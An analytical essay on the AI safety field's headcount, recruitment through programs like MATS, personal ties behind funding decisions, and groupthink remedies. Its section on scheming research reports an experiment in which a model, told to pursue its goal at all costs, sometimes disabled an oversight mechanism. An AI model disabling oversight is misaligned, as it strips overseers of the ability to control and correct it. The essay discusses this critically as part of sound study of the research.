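The most detailed counts of people working on AI safety come from Stephen McAleese. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he estimated that the field had about 400 full-time workers, 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. In 2025 he raised the total to about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

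McAleese searched for organizations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, then estimated the number of staff at each from its website, LinkedIn and published output. Where only some employees worked on safety, he guessed what fraction did.

One critic objected that McAleese's estimate counts people at AI safety organizations rather than people who work on AI safety. It misses academics and others who do the same research without using the label, and McAleese agreed. It also overcounts somewhat. An employee of one Cambridge center, listed with 25 workers, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. But McAleese has mostly revised his figures for earlier years upward, and another commenter inferred that the true number of technical workers might be 50 to 100% higher than his latest figure.

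Other definitions give very different numbers. In the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller collected for 2020 to 2025, 9,634 authors had written only about safety, 1,233 of them more than once. Many were presumably students, or specialists who gave safety a small part of their time. Counts of safety staff at companies also vary. McAleese counted 15 technical safety workers at OpenAI, while press reports that don't clearly define a safety role have put its safety staff at about 200.

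The rise from 400 to 1,100 also exaggerates the growth, because the later count covers more organizations. In McAleese's own models, technical staff grew by about 21% a year and other staff by about 30%. At those rates, the field would have had about 570 workers in 2022 and roughly doubled in three years instead of nearly tripling. That estimate may understate the growth, because he assumed that every organization has had its present staff since it was founded.

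No comparable headcount for 2026 seems to exist. The closest figure is Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research programs this year. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) quotes this estimate. MATS, one of the largest programs, reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. If that held for every program, 2026 would add 1,600 to 2,000 people, more than McAleese's total count for 2025. Either the field is growing very fast, or many graduates of other programs don't find such work, or some people attend several programs and are counted each time.

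### Why growth does not show commitment to the work

In a hypothetical organization of forty researchers, everybody works on a single system for monitoring AI agents, and each team needs the others' results. In another of the same size, each researcher has a separate project, and they meet mainly at lunch. Headcount doesn't show that the first organization has a shared task while the second may have only a shared mission.

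Much of AI safety resembles the second organization. Koehler (2025), who runs the web program at 80,000 Hours, argues in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* that nobody yet has a reliable method that more people and money could scale up. She compares the effort to a startup still trying out products, but accepts that some areas, such as computer chip governance, have clearer agendas.

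Pay is another explanation for growth. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that some employers offer technical safety researchers starting pay of around $1 million a year, including equity. He adds that the jobs are exciting and high-status. Someone who stays for those reasons has what Tziner called an instrumental attachment to the job, but is not necessarily committed to the work.

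Money can't be the only reason people join MATS. Thomas-Walters reports that 30% of MATS alumni who answered a survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. They may have wanted to do the research, help prevent a catastrophe or meet people in the field, but their answers don't show which.

Even ratings designed to separate task commitment from mission commitment may fail to do so. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors rate participants on four things, including how well they carry out research and how far they share the program's mission. But in its wider review of selection, MATS (2026) found that a single factor explained 60 to 70% of the variation in mentors' ratings, so participants who scored well on one thing tended to score well on all four. MATS suspects a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating.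 Personal liking could be part of that impression.

### From a student group to a job

Nadia, an invented computer science student, shows where each bond could form. She joins the AI safety group at her university and reads papers with the other members over pizza. They have no shared project, so if she keeps coming, it is probably for the company or the ideas. She may never join an effective altruism group; MacAskill says AI safety groups are often displacing them on campuses.

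She then applies to MATS. Its applicant pool grew from 1,184 to 2,210 over five cohorts, though it shrank twice, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026. Each mentor or group of mentors used to review their own applicants, but in 2026 MATS introduced a central review, in which a language model screened and scored applications before mentors ranked those who remained. For experimental research, half the score came from research skills, 35% from technical ability and 15% from soft skills. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, discussed entry in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, which says that in practice applicants need some tangible research output. Nadia's application therefore depends heavily on work she has already done.

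Knowing someone also helps. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compared applicants with and without a referee from an AI safety organization.

| Referee from an AI safety organization? | Applicants | Ranked by at least one mentor | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 250 | 49 | 19.6% |
| No | 1,953 | 140 | 7.2% |

Applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization were almost three times as likely to make a mentor's list. This doesn't prove favoritism, since people who have worked at such an organization usually have relevant experience, and a referee may be a former supervisor with no personal affection for the applicant. The circle is also open to outsiders. In the raw numbers, about three-quarters of the people whom mentors ranked had no such referee.

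MATS also asks Nadia to put AI risks in order of importance and scores her answer against a reference ranking. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth on this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. How many kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had tried made hardly any difference. MATS regards the score as a sign that people want to do the work for the right reasons, but it measures agreement with the reference ranking more directly than commitment. A careful applicant who thinks that ranking is mistaken would lose points, which is the kind of selection for similarity that Cremer criticized in effective altruism. The score is still a modest predictor of whether mentors rank an applicant. A randomly picked ranked applicant would outscore a randomly picked unranked one about 65% of the time.

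If Nadia gets into MATS, she spends twelve weeks on a research project in Berkeley, in London or remotely. The program pays for housing and meals and gives her a mentor and a research manager. Friendship and shared work become hardest to separate at this stage. She and another participant may become friends because they spend three weeks fixing the same code, or they may start working together because they get on at dinner, and their joint paper would look the same in both cases.

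About 75% of MATS participants continue into an extension of the program. MATS selects them based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their research. The endorsement leaves more room for personal liking than the review, which is based on the work itself.

Nadia's next job could come through either bond. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, 32 credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. MATS wrote in its summary that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but its table ranks skills first. The survey had 123 respondents, all volunteers, so neither ranking should carry much weight. About one alumnus in ten has co-founded an AI safety startup. If Nadia starts one with her housemate from the program, their friendship will become part of the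 organization's structure.

None of this shows how much the program changed her career or her relationships. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 training programs she examined had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. She proposes comparing applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. Programs could use the same design to study cohesion by asking both groups, a year later, how many close friends and research collaborators they had in the field.

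People who don't do research enter the field differently. Few programs train operations staff or organizers, and Żurek thinks personal connections are the most promising way into these roles. Hundreds of people may apply for one of these jobs when it is advertised, but employers often want someone who already understands the field. A research team may therefore hire its office manager through friends even if it recruits its scientists through open competition.

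### Do newcomers still identify with effective altruism or rationalism?

There seems to be no published figure for the share of AI safety workers who call themselves effective altruists or rationalists, but there are signs that both labels matter less than they did. Of the effective altruists surveyed in 2014, 39.1% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, compared with fewer than 10% of those surveyed in 2024. *The soul of EA is in trouble* (2025) describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to identify as effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety.

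That essay's main example is a retreat for about 25 people, run by a former effective altruism group that had changed its name. Only three or four attendees were vegetarian or vegan, where the writer would once have expected about 70%. The writer fictionalized the story, so we can't base any estimate on it. Even the broader trend shows a change in which groups people identify with more than in who their friends are, because a person can drop a label and keep the same housemates.

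### Should AI safety have its own movement?

In 2023 MacAskill argued that AI safety had become big enough to have its own movement, separate from effective altruism. He feared that it would otherwise crowd out effective altruism's work on global poverty and animal welfare. He also said he had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Barnes (2023) tentatively proposed that AI safety should grow among machine learning researchers while effective altruism grew in other directions.

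A separate movement might also reach people the existing one misses. One commenter on Barnes's proposal had met someone at an effective altruism conference who hadn't known such events covered AI safety until another person suggested going. A commenter replying to MacAskill went further, suggesting that AI safety need not be a movement at all. Most people in global health simply have jobs in it, and the commenter thought that working this way would help prevent groupthink.

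Koehler argues that effective altruism should stay involved in AI safety. Because nobody knows which projects will help, she thinks the field needs people who keep reconsidering their goals and reason explicitly about what is right. She thinks the professional AI safety community focuses on concrete work and revisits basic questions less often. *The soul of EA is in trouble* adds that organizations may play down their original purpose to gain influence and then forget it. A commenter describes how hiring could cause this. New experts would shift the culture slightly, the staff who care most about catastrophic risk would leave, and the shift would speed up.

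These are good reasons to want some people who question the field's direction, but weaker reasons to want a particular community. Cremer complained that effective altruism itself discouraged deep disagreement. In a later essay, MacAskill claims that effective altruists tend to do more valuable safety work than others, but he says he can't share many of his examples. Instead he quotes a list of prominent researchers with ties to the movement. But effective altruists entered the field early, so they would be prominent even if they were no better than later arrivals.

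Separation might change less than either side expects. Supporters of separate conferences conceded that the same people would attend both at first. University AI safety groups now get most of their support from Kairos, which spun out of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Members of a new movement could also come to identify with it as a group, and Hogg and Hains linked group identification to groupthink symptoms more closely than they linked friendship. Hiring from outside the existing circle would probably loosen its ties more than renaming it would.

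### Which bond is stronger in each part of the field?

No published measurement compares the bonds in any of these five settings, so the confidence levels reflect indirect evidence.

| Part of the field | Probable main bond | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | Shared work | Moderate |
| Independent nonprofits | Shared work, by a small margin | Low |
| Grantmakers | Mission commitment, more than either friendship or a shared task | Low |
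| Policy groups | Shared work in government; mission commitment in advocacy | Low to moderate |
| Local communities | Friendship or group identification | Moderate |

Company teams have managers, deadlines and colleagues assigned to the same project, and a researcher who dislikes her teammates still has strong reasons to stay. The main doubt is whether she stays for the work or the salary. Companies also recruit from the programs where friendships form. The 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* includes the view that most existing fellowships act as internships for the big AI labs.

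The technical organizations on McAleese's list average nine workers each. A group that small may consist entirely of people who finished a program together, or of specialists hired one by one through open competition. Shared work seems slightly more likely to be the main bond because funders and readers expect research from these organizations, but a survey of twenty of them could easily reverse that judgment.

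Julian Hazell, formerly of Coefficient Giving, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. One grantmaker has said that funders usually have to choose between inexperienced candidates who share their values and experienced outsiders who may not, and that the inexperienced candidates are usually the better bet. This suggests that funders hire for mission commitment. Friendships with colleagues and applicants are also likely in such a small profession, but recent growth may have diluted them. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, for example, tripled in a year.

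In policy, McAleese counted 75 workers at Britain's AI Security Institute, including its technical staff, and 50 at the European AI Office. Government jobs can require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, and these requirements bring in people from outside the Berkeley circle. Campaigners at advocacy groups, by contrast, often join for the cause and may work on separate activities in separate cities.

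Local communities usually have no shared product, and people can leave without losing a salary. Members come for conversation, friends and the feeling of belonging to something important. A student group that runs its own research project may be an exception, because members who came only to socialize will probably stop turning up when the experiments get tedious.

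## Have these ties changed decisions in AI safety?

Personal ties have probably affected some decisions in AI safety, but no public case clearly shows people deciding badly because they were friends. The strongest candidate is a $30 million grant from 2017, but the funder had strategic reasons that might have led to the same choice without any friendship.

Proving that a tie changed a decision requires knowing what the same people would have decided without it, which outsiders almost never know. We can still check how close the people were, whether they relied on that closeness, and whether something else, such as money or shared evidence, explains the decision just as well.

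### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended granting OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee its safety and governance work.

Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties in its public account of its grant to OpenAI, *OpenAI — General Support* (2017).

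The account also gives some reason to think the ties mattered. Open Philanthropy expected "informal relationships" between the two staffs to help them communicate. It judged OpenAI and DeepMind the most suitable labs based largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked for OpenAI. It called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us", the kind of judgment that Cremer distrusted. It did not say whether Karnofsky, Amodei or Christiano had stayed out of the decision.

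Friendship is only part of this conflict of interest. Amodei and Christiano had chosen to work at OpenAI, so they would have had reason to think well of it even if they had never met Karnofsky.

The strategic case for the grant was also fairly strong. Open Philanthropy wanted to be closely involved with a lab that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, a lab like that would have far more influence than any organization working only on safety. Google already owned DeepMind, so of the two labs, probably only OpenAI could offer a charity a board seat. A funder who reasoned this way would have wanted the deal even if none of the people involved had lived together.

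Critics focused on the size of the grant. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a LessWrong essay, says the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Yet the essay also notes that $30 million was only about 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI expected to have. The writer argues that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. If giving that endorsement tied Open Philanthropy socially to OpenAI, the grant may have strengthened the ties as well as resulting from them.

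The comments on the essay include some evidence against favoritism. One commenter noted that Christiano worked closely with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), yet Open Philanthropy had given MIRI only $500,000. Good relations with an adviser evidently didn't guarantee a large grant. Another commenter, who seems to have been one of the advisers, said the advisers disagreed about which research directions were most promising. If that is right, Open Philanthropy was at least hearing more than one view on that question.

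Karnofsky defended the grant in 2023 on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also said that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also defended the grant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* He thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. He thought OpenAI would most likely have raised money from investors and created its for-profit arm a little earlier than it did in 2019.

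A critic in the same discussion replied that frontier research is a gamble, so more money buys more chances. Suppose every $1 million gives a lab a 1% chance of a breakthrough. For a lab with $100 million, another $30 million raises the chance of at least one breakthrough from 63% to 73%. For a lab with $1 billion, another $30 million makes almost no difference. Moskovitz's defense is therefore stronger if OpenAI could have drawn on the full sum its founders had pledged. But this argument is about how much harm the grant did, and a harmful grant can be an honest mistake.

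The clearest effect of a personal tie came later, when Karnofsky left OpenAI's board after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic, a competitor. He cited a potential conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership, and the marriage helped end Karnofsky's part in it. The three years of funding had run out by then, so he might have left soon anyway.

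Mission commitment and strategy explain the grant better than friendship does, though friendship and family ties probably made the deal easier and may have made Open Philanthropy more trusting. Commitment to a shared task explains little, because the two organizations had no joint project to defend before the grant. I have low to moderate confidence in this view. An assessment written at the time by someone with no ties to OpenAI could change it considerably.

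### The popularity of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of an AI model produce its behavior. It became popular through many separate choices by students, mentors, employers and funders, so there is no single decision to examine.

According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Those groups do have ties. Karnofsky is married to one of Anthropic's founders, and Moskovitz was among the investors in a $124 million funding round for the company. But an investment gives a funder a financial reason to favor a company's approach, with or without friendship. To show that the ties steered research, Hendrycks would need examples of interpretability projects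 that won money over better proposals.

In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more mundane explanation for why academics who study language processing had taken up interpretability. Transformer quotes them as writing, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." At least the first two incentives would work just as well among strangers. These incentives also help explain why interpretability spread to universities, where many researchers had no social connection to Anthropic.

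Other language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. We would expect this from people who mostly read one another's work and talk to one another. The complaint is better evidence that the group is missing useful knowledge than that its members chose the wrong subject.

Interpretability also appeals to researchers for reasons unrelated to friendship. If a model might mislead the people testing it, a way to read its internal workings would be valuable, so the research can be worth doing even if it is likely to fail. In early 2024, about 125 alignment researchers answered a survey reported in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations, which are tests of what models can and will do, and least enthusiastic about theoretical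 work. AE Studio suspects that researchers favor these subjects because they offer more tangible, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. The company works on neglected approaches, so it has an interest in saying that popular ones are overrated, but its explanation is plausible and doesn't depend on friendships among researchers.

In late 2025 Google DeepMind announced a change that Transformer describes as effectively pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. This counts a little against the idea that researchers are too attached to the method, or to each other, to give it up, but only a little, because a manager can reassign staff regardless of how the staff feel about the old project. The change also doesn't show that the critics were right about the method, since companies also redirect research for commercial reasons.

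Incentives and a sincere belief in the method probably account for most of interpretability's popularity, and they explain it better than friendship or task commitment does. Shared mentors and funders may have made that belief more uniform than the evidence justified. A useful test would compare researchers who entered the field in the same year, some through programs in Berkeley and London and others through universities with no ties to either. If interpretability were equally popular in both groups, Hendrycks's explanation would look weak.

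### AI scheming and talking apes

A third dispute is over a scientific judgment, whether current AI systems already scheme. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. It argues that research on scheming repeats mistakes from the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists thought they were teaching apes to use language.

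The psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, much like a child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have been coining a phrase, as her admirers believed, or signing separately that she saw water and a bird. Researchers recorded such impressive moments without working out how often they would occur by chance.

Herbert Terrace, another psychologist, began with similar hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim. When he recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and analyzed them systematically, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim with the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, mostly repeated a request for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

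Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the study of AI scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and unclear theories. In one experiment they describe, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. The researchers called this scheming, but a skeptic could reply that the model was taking a forceful instruction literally.

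Summerfield and colleagues also blame the community. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they attribute most of the claims to "a small set of overlapping authors" from a tight-knit community and warn of researcher bias and groupthink. They describe this as a risk, and their evidence supports no more than that. Overlapping authorship is a sign of shared work, but people can work together without being friends. To show that closeness lowered standards, someone would have to compare these papers with equally new research by people who barely know each other.

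The ape research is also a poor example of groupthink among friends, because the affection that clouded judgment was mainly for the animals. Francine Patterson, who raised the gorilla Koko, called herself Koko's mother. Researchers also hoped for fame. The closest parallel in AI safety would be a researcher attached to a striking result or to the belief that AI is dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that researchers sincerely worried about AI may read too much into alarming behavior.

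Haste is another explanation for weak controls. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for scheming, told Transformer that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Researchers who believe that will publish early whether or not their colleagues are friends. Summerfield and colleagues accept that releasing preliminary findings can be useful. They also give reasons to take scheming seriously, such as that training often rewards something slightly different from what developers want, and that models learn from text full of human deception. Their criticisms apply to studies published by mid-2025 and don't settle whether later models scheme.

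If researchers overstated the early evidence, mission commitment and haste are better explanations than friendship. Commitment to a task may also have contributed, since people who have built a test want it to find something. But Terrace was committed to his project too, and he discovered the problem himself. The field also produced its own skeptics, since the critics of scheming research worked at the UK AI Security Institute and were insiders of a sort.

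### What people in Berkeley kept to themselves

In February 2023 a visitor to Berkeley asked people in its effective altruist circles, most of them involved in AI alignment, which opinions they found hard to express. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, talked more casually with about 30, and published short anonymous accounts drawn from about ten of them.

Two of the accounts clearly involve friendship. One person doubted that Anthropic's deal to get computing power from Google was good for the world, but said nothing to friends who worked at Anthropic. He worried they would wonder whose side he was on, and he also thought he might apply for a job there. Another person suspected a friend's work at an AI lab could be catastrophic, but he was unsure and didn't want to endanger the friendship by pressing the point.

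People mention career and reputation at least as often as friendship as reasons for holding back. A young researcher avoided asking basic questions because potential mentors might dismiss him. A former employee of an AI organization toned down his criticism of its management because the field was small and he might need its goodwill. Both would have had the same reasons to be cautious around colleagues they didn't like.

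Social contact can help some people without silencing anyone. In one account, a newcomer happened to meet an established professional, who invited him to an after-hours office party. There he talked to prominent alignment researchers and heard ideas that might help his research. An equally able person who missed that first conversation would not have known about the party.

These accounts can't show how common self-censorship is, because the visitor asked directly about difficulties and chose some accounts because they were surprising. Many interviewees also changed their minds. By publication a few months later, they had withdrawn or weakened five of the six accounts about holding back at work. The man who had doubts about Anthropic's deal now felt less reluctance with friends, but as much as before with more distant acquaintances. That fits Westphal and Bednar's finding that directors with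 more friends on a board misjudged their colleagues' views less, though one case is very weak evidence.

None of the accounts describes a grant or hire that would have gone differently without these ties. The closest example is a researcher who stayed out of LessWrong's 2021 review of past posts. He disliked criticizing other people's research because it led to long, tiring arguments.

Two anonymous comments in an essay on effective altruism describe deference instead of silence. One person noticed that when a highly respected member changes their mind, many others quickly do the same. The other thought too many people assume some group has already worked everything out. People can defer like this to someone they have never met. The essay's writer, who wanted effective altruism to be less of a community, admitted that groupthink is hard to distinguish from justified agreement until something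 goes wrong.

Dependence on funders may also keep people quiet. One forum commenter believed that Open Philanthropy no longer minded criticism of OpenAI, but that criticizing Anthropic was still slightly risky for people who wanted Open Philanthropy's money. This is only one person's impression, but if it is correct, giving researchers more than one source of funding might help, while making them less friendly with each other would not.

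### Do researchers know what their colleagues think?

If fear of disagreement kept many researchers quiet, they should be bad at guessing one another's views. AE Studio tested this by asking alignment researchers for their own opinions and then asking them to predict what the community believed.

| Subject | What researchers thought | What they expected others to think |
|---|---|---|
| Most promising research directions | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | Much the same |
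| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
| Safety research and making AI more capable | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Making alignment more multidisciplinary | More than 55% in favor | Lukewarm |

The result on research directions is the best evidence against a false consensus about interpretability. Researchers said they found it promising and correctly guessed that their colleagues did too. They could still all be mistaken, and they seemed to worry about this themselves. They generally thought current research left out many plausible approaches, and some described the field as insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers.

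The wrong guesses about others' views on AGI look more like pluralistic ignorance. A researcher who privately expected AGI to take longer than five years may have thought she was in a minority, even though most of the sample agreed with her. She might then have picked a quick project over a better one that needed more time. The survey had no question about whether anyone did this.

AE Studio found a similar gap among about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. On a five-point scale, they rated the promise of work on AI and other existential risks at 3.84 on average, but expected the community to rate it at 4.43. AE Studio noted that the distribution of funding was closer to these predictions than to people's actual views, and suggested that members had mistaken major funders' priorities for the community's. That would explain the error even if members were willing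 to speak openly among friends.

Some of the errors may also come from the sample. AE Studio recruited through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and compared predictions about the whole community with respondents' own views. If the people who expected AGI soonest were too busy to fill in a survey, the predictions could have been more accurate than they looked. AE Studio didn't ask who was friends with whom, so we can't tell whether close colleagues guessed better or worse than strangers.

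### Open disagreement

Some people have criticized their friends' work in public. Within weeks of the OpenAI grant, Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI would either speed up a dangerous race with DeepMind or, if its work had little to do with superintelligence, draw attention away from the real problem. Hoffman had once shared a house with Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, and praised him in the post as one of the most careful thinkers on AI safety.

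Christiano commented after another reader called him careless and said he relied on unstated assumptions. He called the remark frustrating and asked which assumptions the reader meant. The reader later published a full critique of Christiano's approach. Other commenters attacked Hoffman's argument. Some pointed out that several large labs were already competing, so it made little sense to describe a race between two. Another called OpenAI "a massive boon".

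More worryingly, Hoffman reported that he had talked to many people concerned about AI risk and that none would say they themselves thought OpenAI's original plan was a good idea, although they often tried to make the best case for OpenAI. Yet he saw few public complaints. This could mean that private doubt was widespread, or it could reflect whom Hoffman talked to, since some commenters on his post defended OpenAI without hesitation.

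A few examples of public criticism can't tell us how often friends hold back, because cases where someone stayed silent are harder to find. Hoffman and Christiano were also former housemates, and it may be easier to criticize someone you no longer live with. But the examples do show that close ties in AI safety don't make serious public criticism impossible. It is harder to tell whether criticism comes early enough to affect decisions. Hoffman, for example, published his after Open Philanthropy had announced the grant.

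### Isolated groups and the wider community

The most extreme failures near AI safety happened in small groups that had isolated themselves. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025), Ozy Brennan talked to ten people associated with groups on the edges of the rationalist community. Brennan is a rationalist and knew some of these people, which probably made them more candid but may also have made the article kinder to the community.

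Leverage Research, one of these groups, tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers lived together and mostly socialized and dated within the organization, which also provided their meals and handled their mail. Its research teams kept their work secret from one another. Many members came to believe that demons, at first a metaphor for mental processes, were real. The leader of Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp, used a simpler method to create a false consensus. When a follower objected to something the leader had done, the leader asked several others what they thought, then sent one who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

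Brennan calls the wider rationalist community "remarkably functional" by comparison. Its members argue in public, and most can leave one group without losing everyone they know. The AI safety community is more like this wider community than like Leverage, although someone in Berkeley whose home, job and friends all come from the field has less protection than most.

Living together doesn't seem to be enough to cause trouble. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also recruited young people who believed they were helping to save the world. Former residents remember learning to drive and program, and playing games that tested their judgment. Even within Leverage, teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed healthier than teams that spent many hours examining one another's minds. Brennan concludes that groups do better when they can tell from results in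 the outside world whether they are succeeding.

This is some of the most direct support in or near AI safety for the idea that a shared task protects a group's judgment, but it compares only a few groups and relies on the memories of people who chose to talk. Many members of the troubled groups were already poor, traumatized or mentally ill when they joined, and most of the people Brennan interviewed blamed the groups' beliefs more than their social life. The kind of task also matters. Leverage's psychologists were committed to their work too, but nothing outside the group could easily prove them wrong.

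## What lets close colleagues keep disagreeing?

Close colleagues are more likely to keep disagreeing if they have to state their doubts before the group settles on an answer. The best-supported remedies are objections from people who really hold them and leaders who don't press their own views. Few of the experiments involved close friends, so applying their results to colleagues who share a house or an office in Berkeley is an extrapolation.

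### Callaway and Esser's experiment

Callaway and Esser (1984), in *Groupthink: Effects of cohesiveness and problem-solving procedures on group decision making*, tested whether good procedures protect cohesive groups. They told some groups of psychology students that their members were likely to be compatible, and told other groups the opposite. They also instructed some groups, but not others, to consider the alternatives fully. The groups worked on a puzzle about a horse trade and the fire-at-sea survival ranking.

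According to Turner and colleagues, neither the messages about compatibility nor the instructions affected decision quality, disagreement or confidence in the first analysis. Callaway and Esser then re-sorted the groups into three levels based on how cohesive members said their group was. By this measure, groups with intermediate cohesion made the best decisions. Highly cohesive groups were the most confident, and those without instructions disagreed least and tended to make the worst decisions.

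This pattern is only suggestive because Callaway and Esser redefined the categories after seeing that the original ones made no difference. Groups that call themselves cohesive may also differ from other groups in many ways. If members rated their group after the discussion, they may even have called it cohesive because they hadn't argued. Neither the abstract nor Esser's 1998 review reports how many groups fell into each category, so it is hard to judge how easily chance could have produced the result. Aldag and Fuller add that only the results from the survival task supported groupthink theory. Callaway and Esser thought the horse puzzle was a poor test because its one correct answer quickly becomes obvious.

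In a less encouraging follow-up in 1985, Callaway, Marriott and Esser found that decision procedures made highly cohesive groups take longer but didn't improve their decisions. Groups of people with dominant personalities made better decisions, felt less anxious and tended to voice more disagreement. Telling a panel to consider every alternative may therefore do little for a member who finds it stressful to object, and a better procedure would make objecting easier.

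### Writing judgments down before the discussion

A false consensus starts when people with doubts stay quiet, and private written judgments help with this. If all five members of a grant panel write down a score and their main worry before they meet, the chair can see if, say, three of them have doubts. Writing before they talk also keeps their mistakes more independent.

In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, students estimated quantities such as crime figures, and some of them learned what others had guessed. Their estimates moved closer together, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

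Revealing the scores early can also hurt the panel's decision. In experiments published in 2010, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned the others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed. They were then less likely to find the best option when each member held different facts about it. A chair should therefore collect the scores in advance but ask for facts about each application before reading the scores out.

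Holding individuals responsible for a decision may help too. Esser describes a 1991 experiment by Marceline Kroon and colleagues in which group members who had to account for the decision found it harder to agree, shared influence more equally and made better decisions. A second experiment found similar effects on discussion among men but not among women, so the benefit may not be general.

### Leaders who wait and groups that needn't agree

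A leader who speaks last removes one reason for silence, the wish not to contradict her. In *Testing the groupthink model*, Esser reports that members under directive leaders censored themselves more, in addition to having the narrower discussions described above. But these experiments compared leaders who pressed their views with leaders who invited other opinions, and didn't test speaking order by itself. Speaking last may also achieve little among close friends, who probably heard the leader's preferences before the meeting.

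The voting rule can create pressure to agree even when the leader is neutral. Esser cites a 1993 study by Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori in which groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. Because a unanimity rule lets a single doubter block a decision, it gives everyone else a reason to keep pressing her until she gives in.

In one major AI safety funding process, evaluators advise the funder without having to reach a single group verdict. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that twelve evaluators advised the funder Jaan Tallinn. Each estimated how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, then adjusted the estimates after talking to the others. Tallinn chose how far to defer to each evaluator and could make final adjustments. The evaluators worked in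 three tracks, a main one and two with special themes, which sometimes recommended very different amounts. For a research organization called Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, the main track recommended $12,000 and the "freedom" track $1,002,000. The tracks had different priorities, so this gap doesn't reflect disagreement alone.

Giving each grant panelist control of part of the budget can get an unusual project funded even if most of the panel rates it poorly. Suppose one of five panelists rates an odd application 9 out of 10, the other four rate it 3, and all five rate a safe application 5. The safe one wins on average, 5 to 4.2. If each panelist controls a fifth of the budget, the one who rated the odd application 9 can still give it some money. But panelists could also use this freedom to fund a friend's weak project, so the approach needs firm rules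 about conflicts of interest.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a funding round takes six to eight months. It changes its evaluators each round, which makes it harder for one circle of friends to dominate its decisions for years.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A group can assign a devil's advocate to argue against its preferred option, so that it hears objections even when nobody volunteers any. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups that used devil's advocates on a business case made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more eager to keep working together. A panel of friends might therefore give up the practice, even if it improves the panel's decisions.

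Sincere dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that people who heard a genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who heard a devil's advocate. In a 2002 experiment with employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found that real differences of opinion did more than an assigned advocate to reduce groups' tendency to search mainly for information that supported their first choice.

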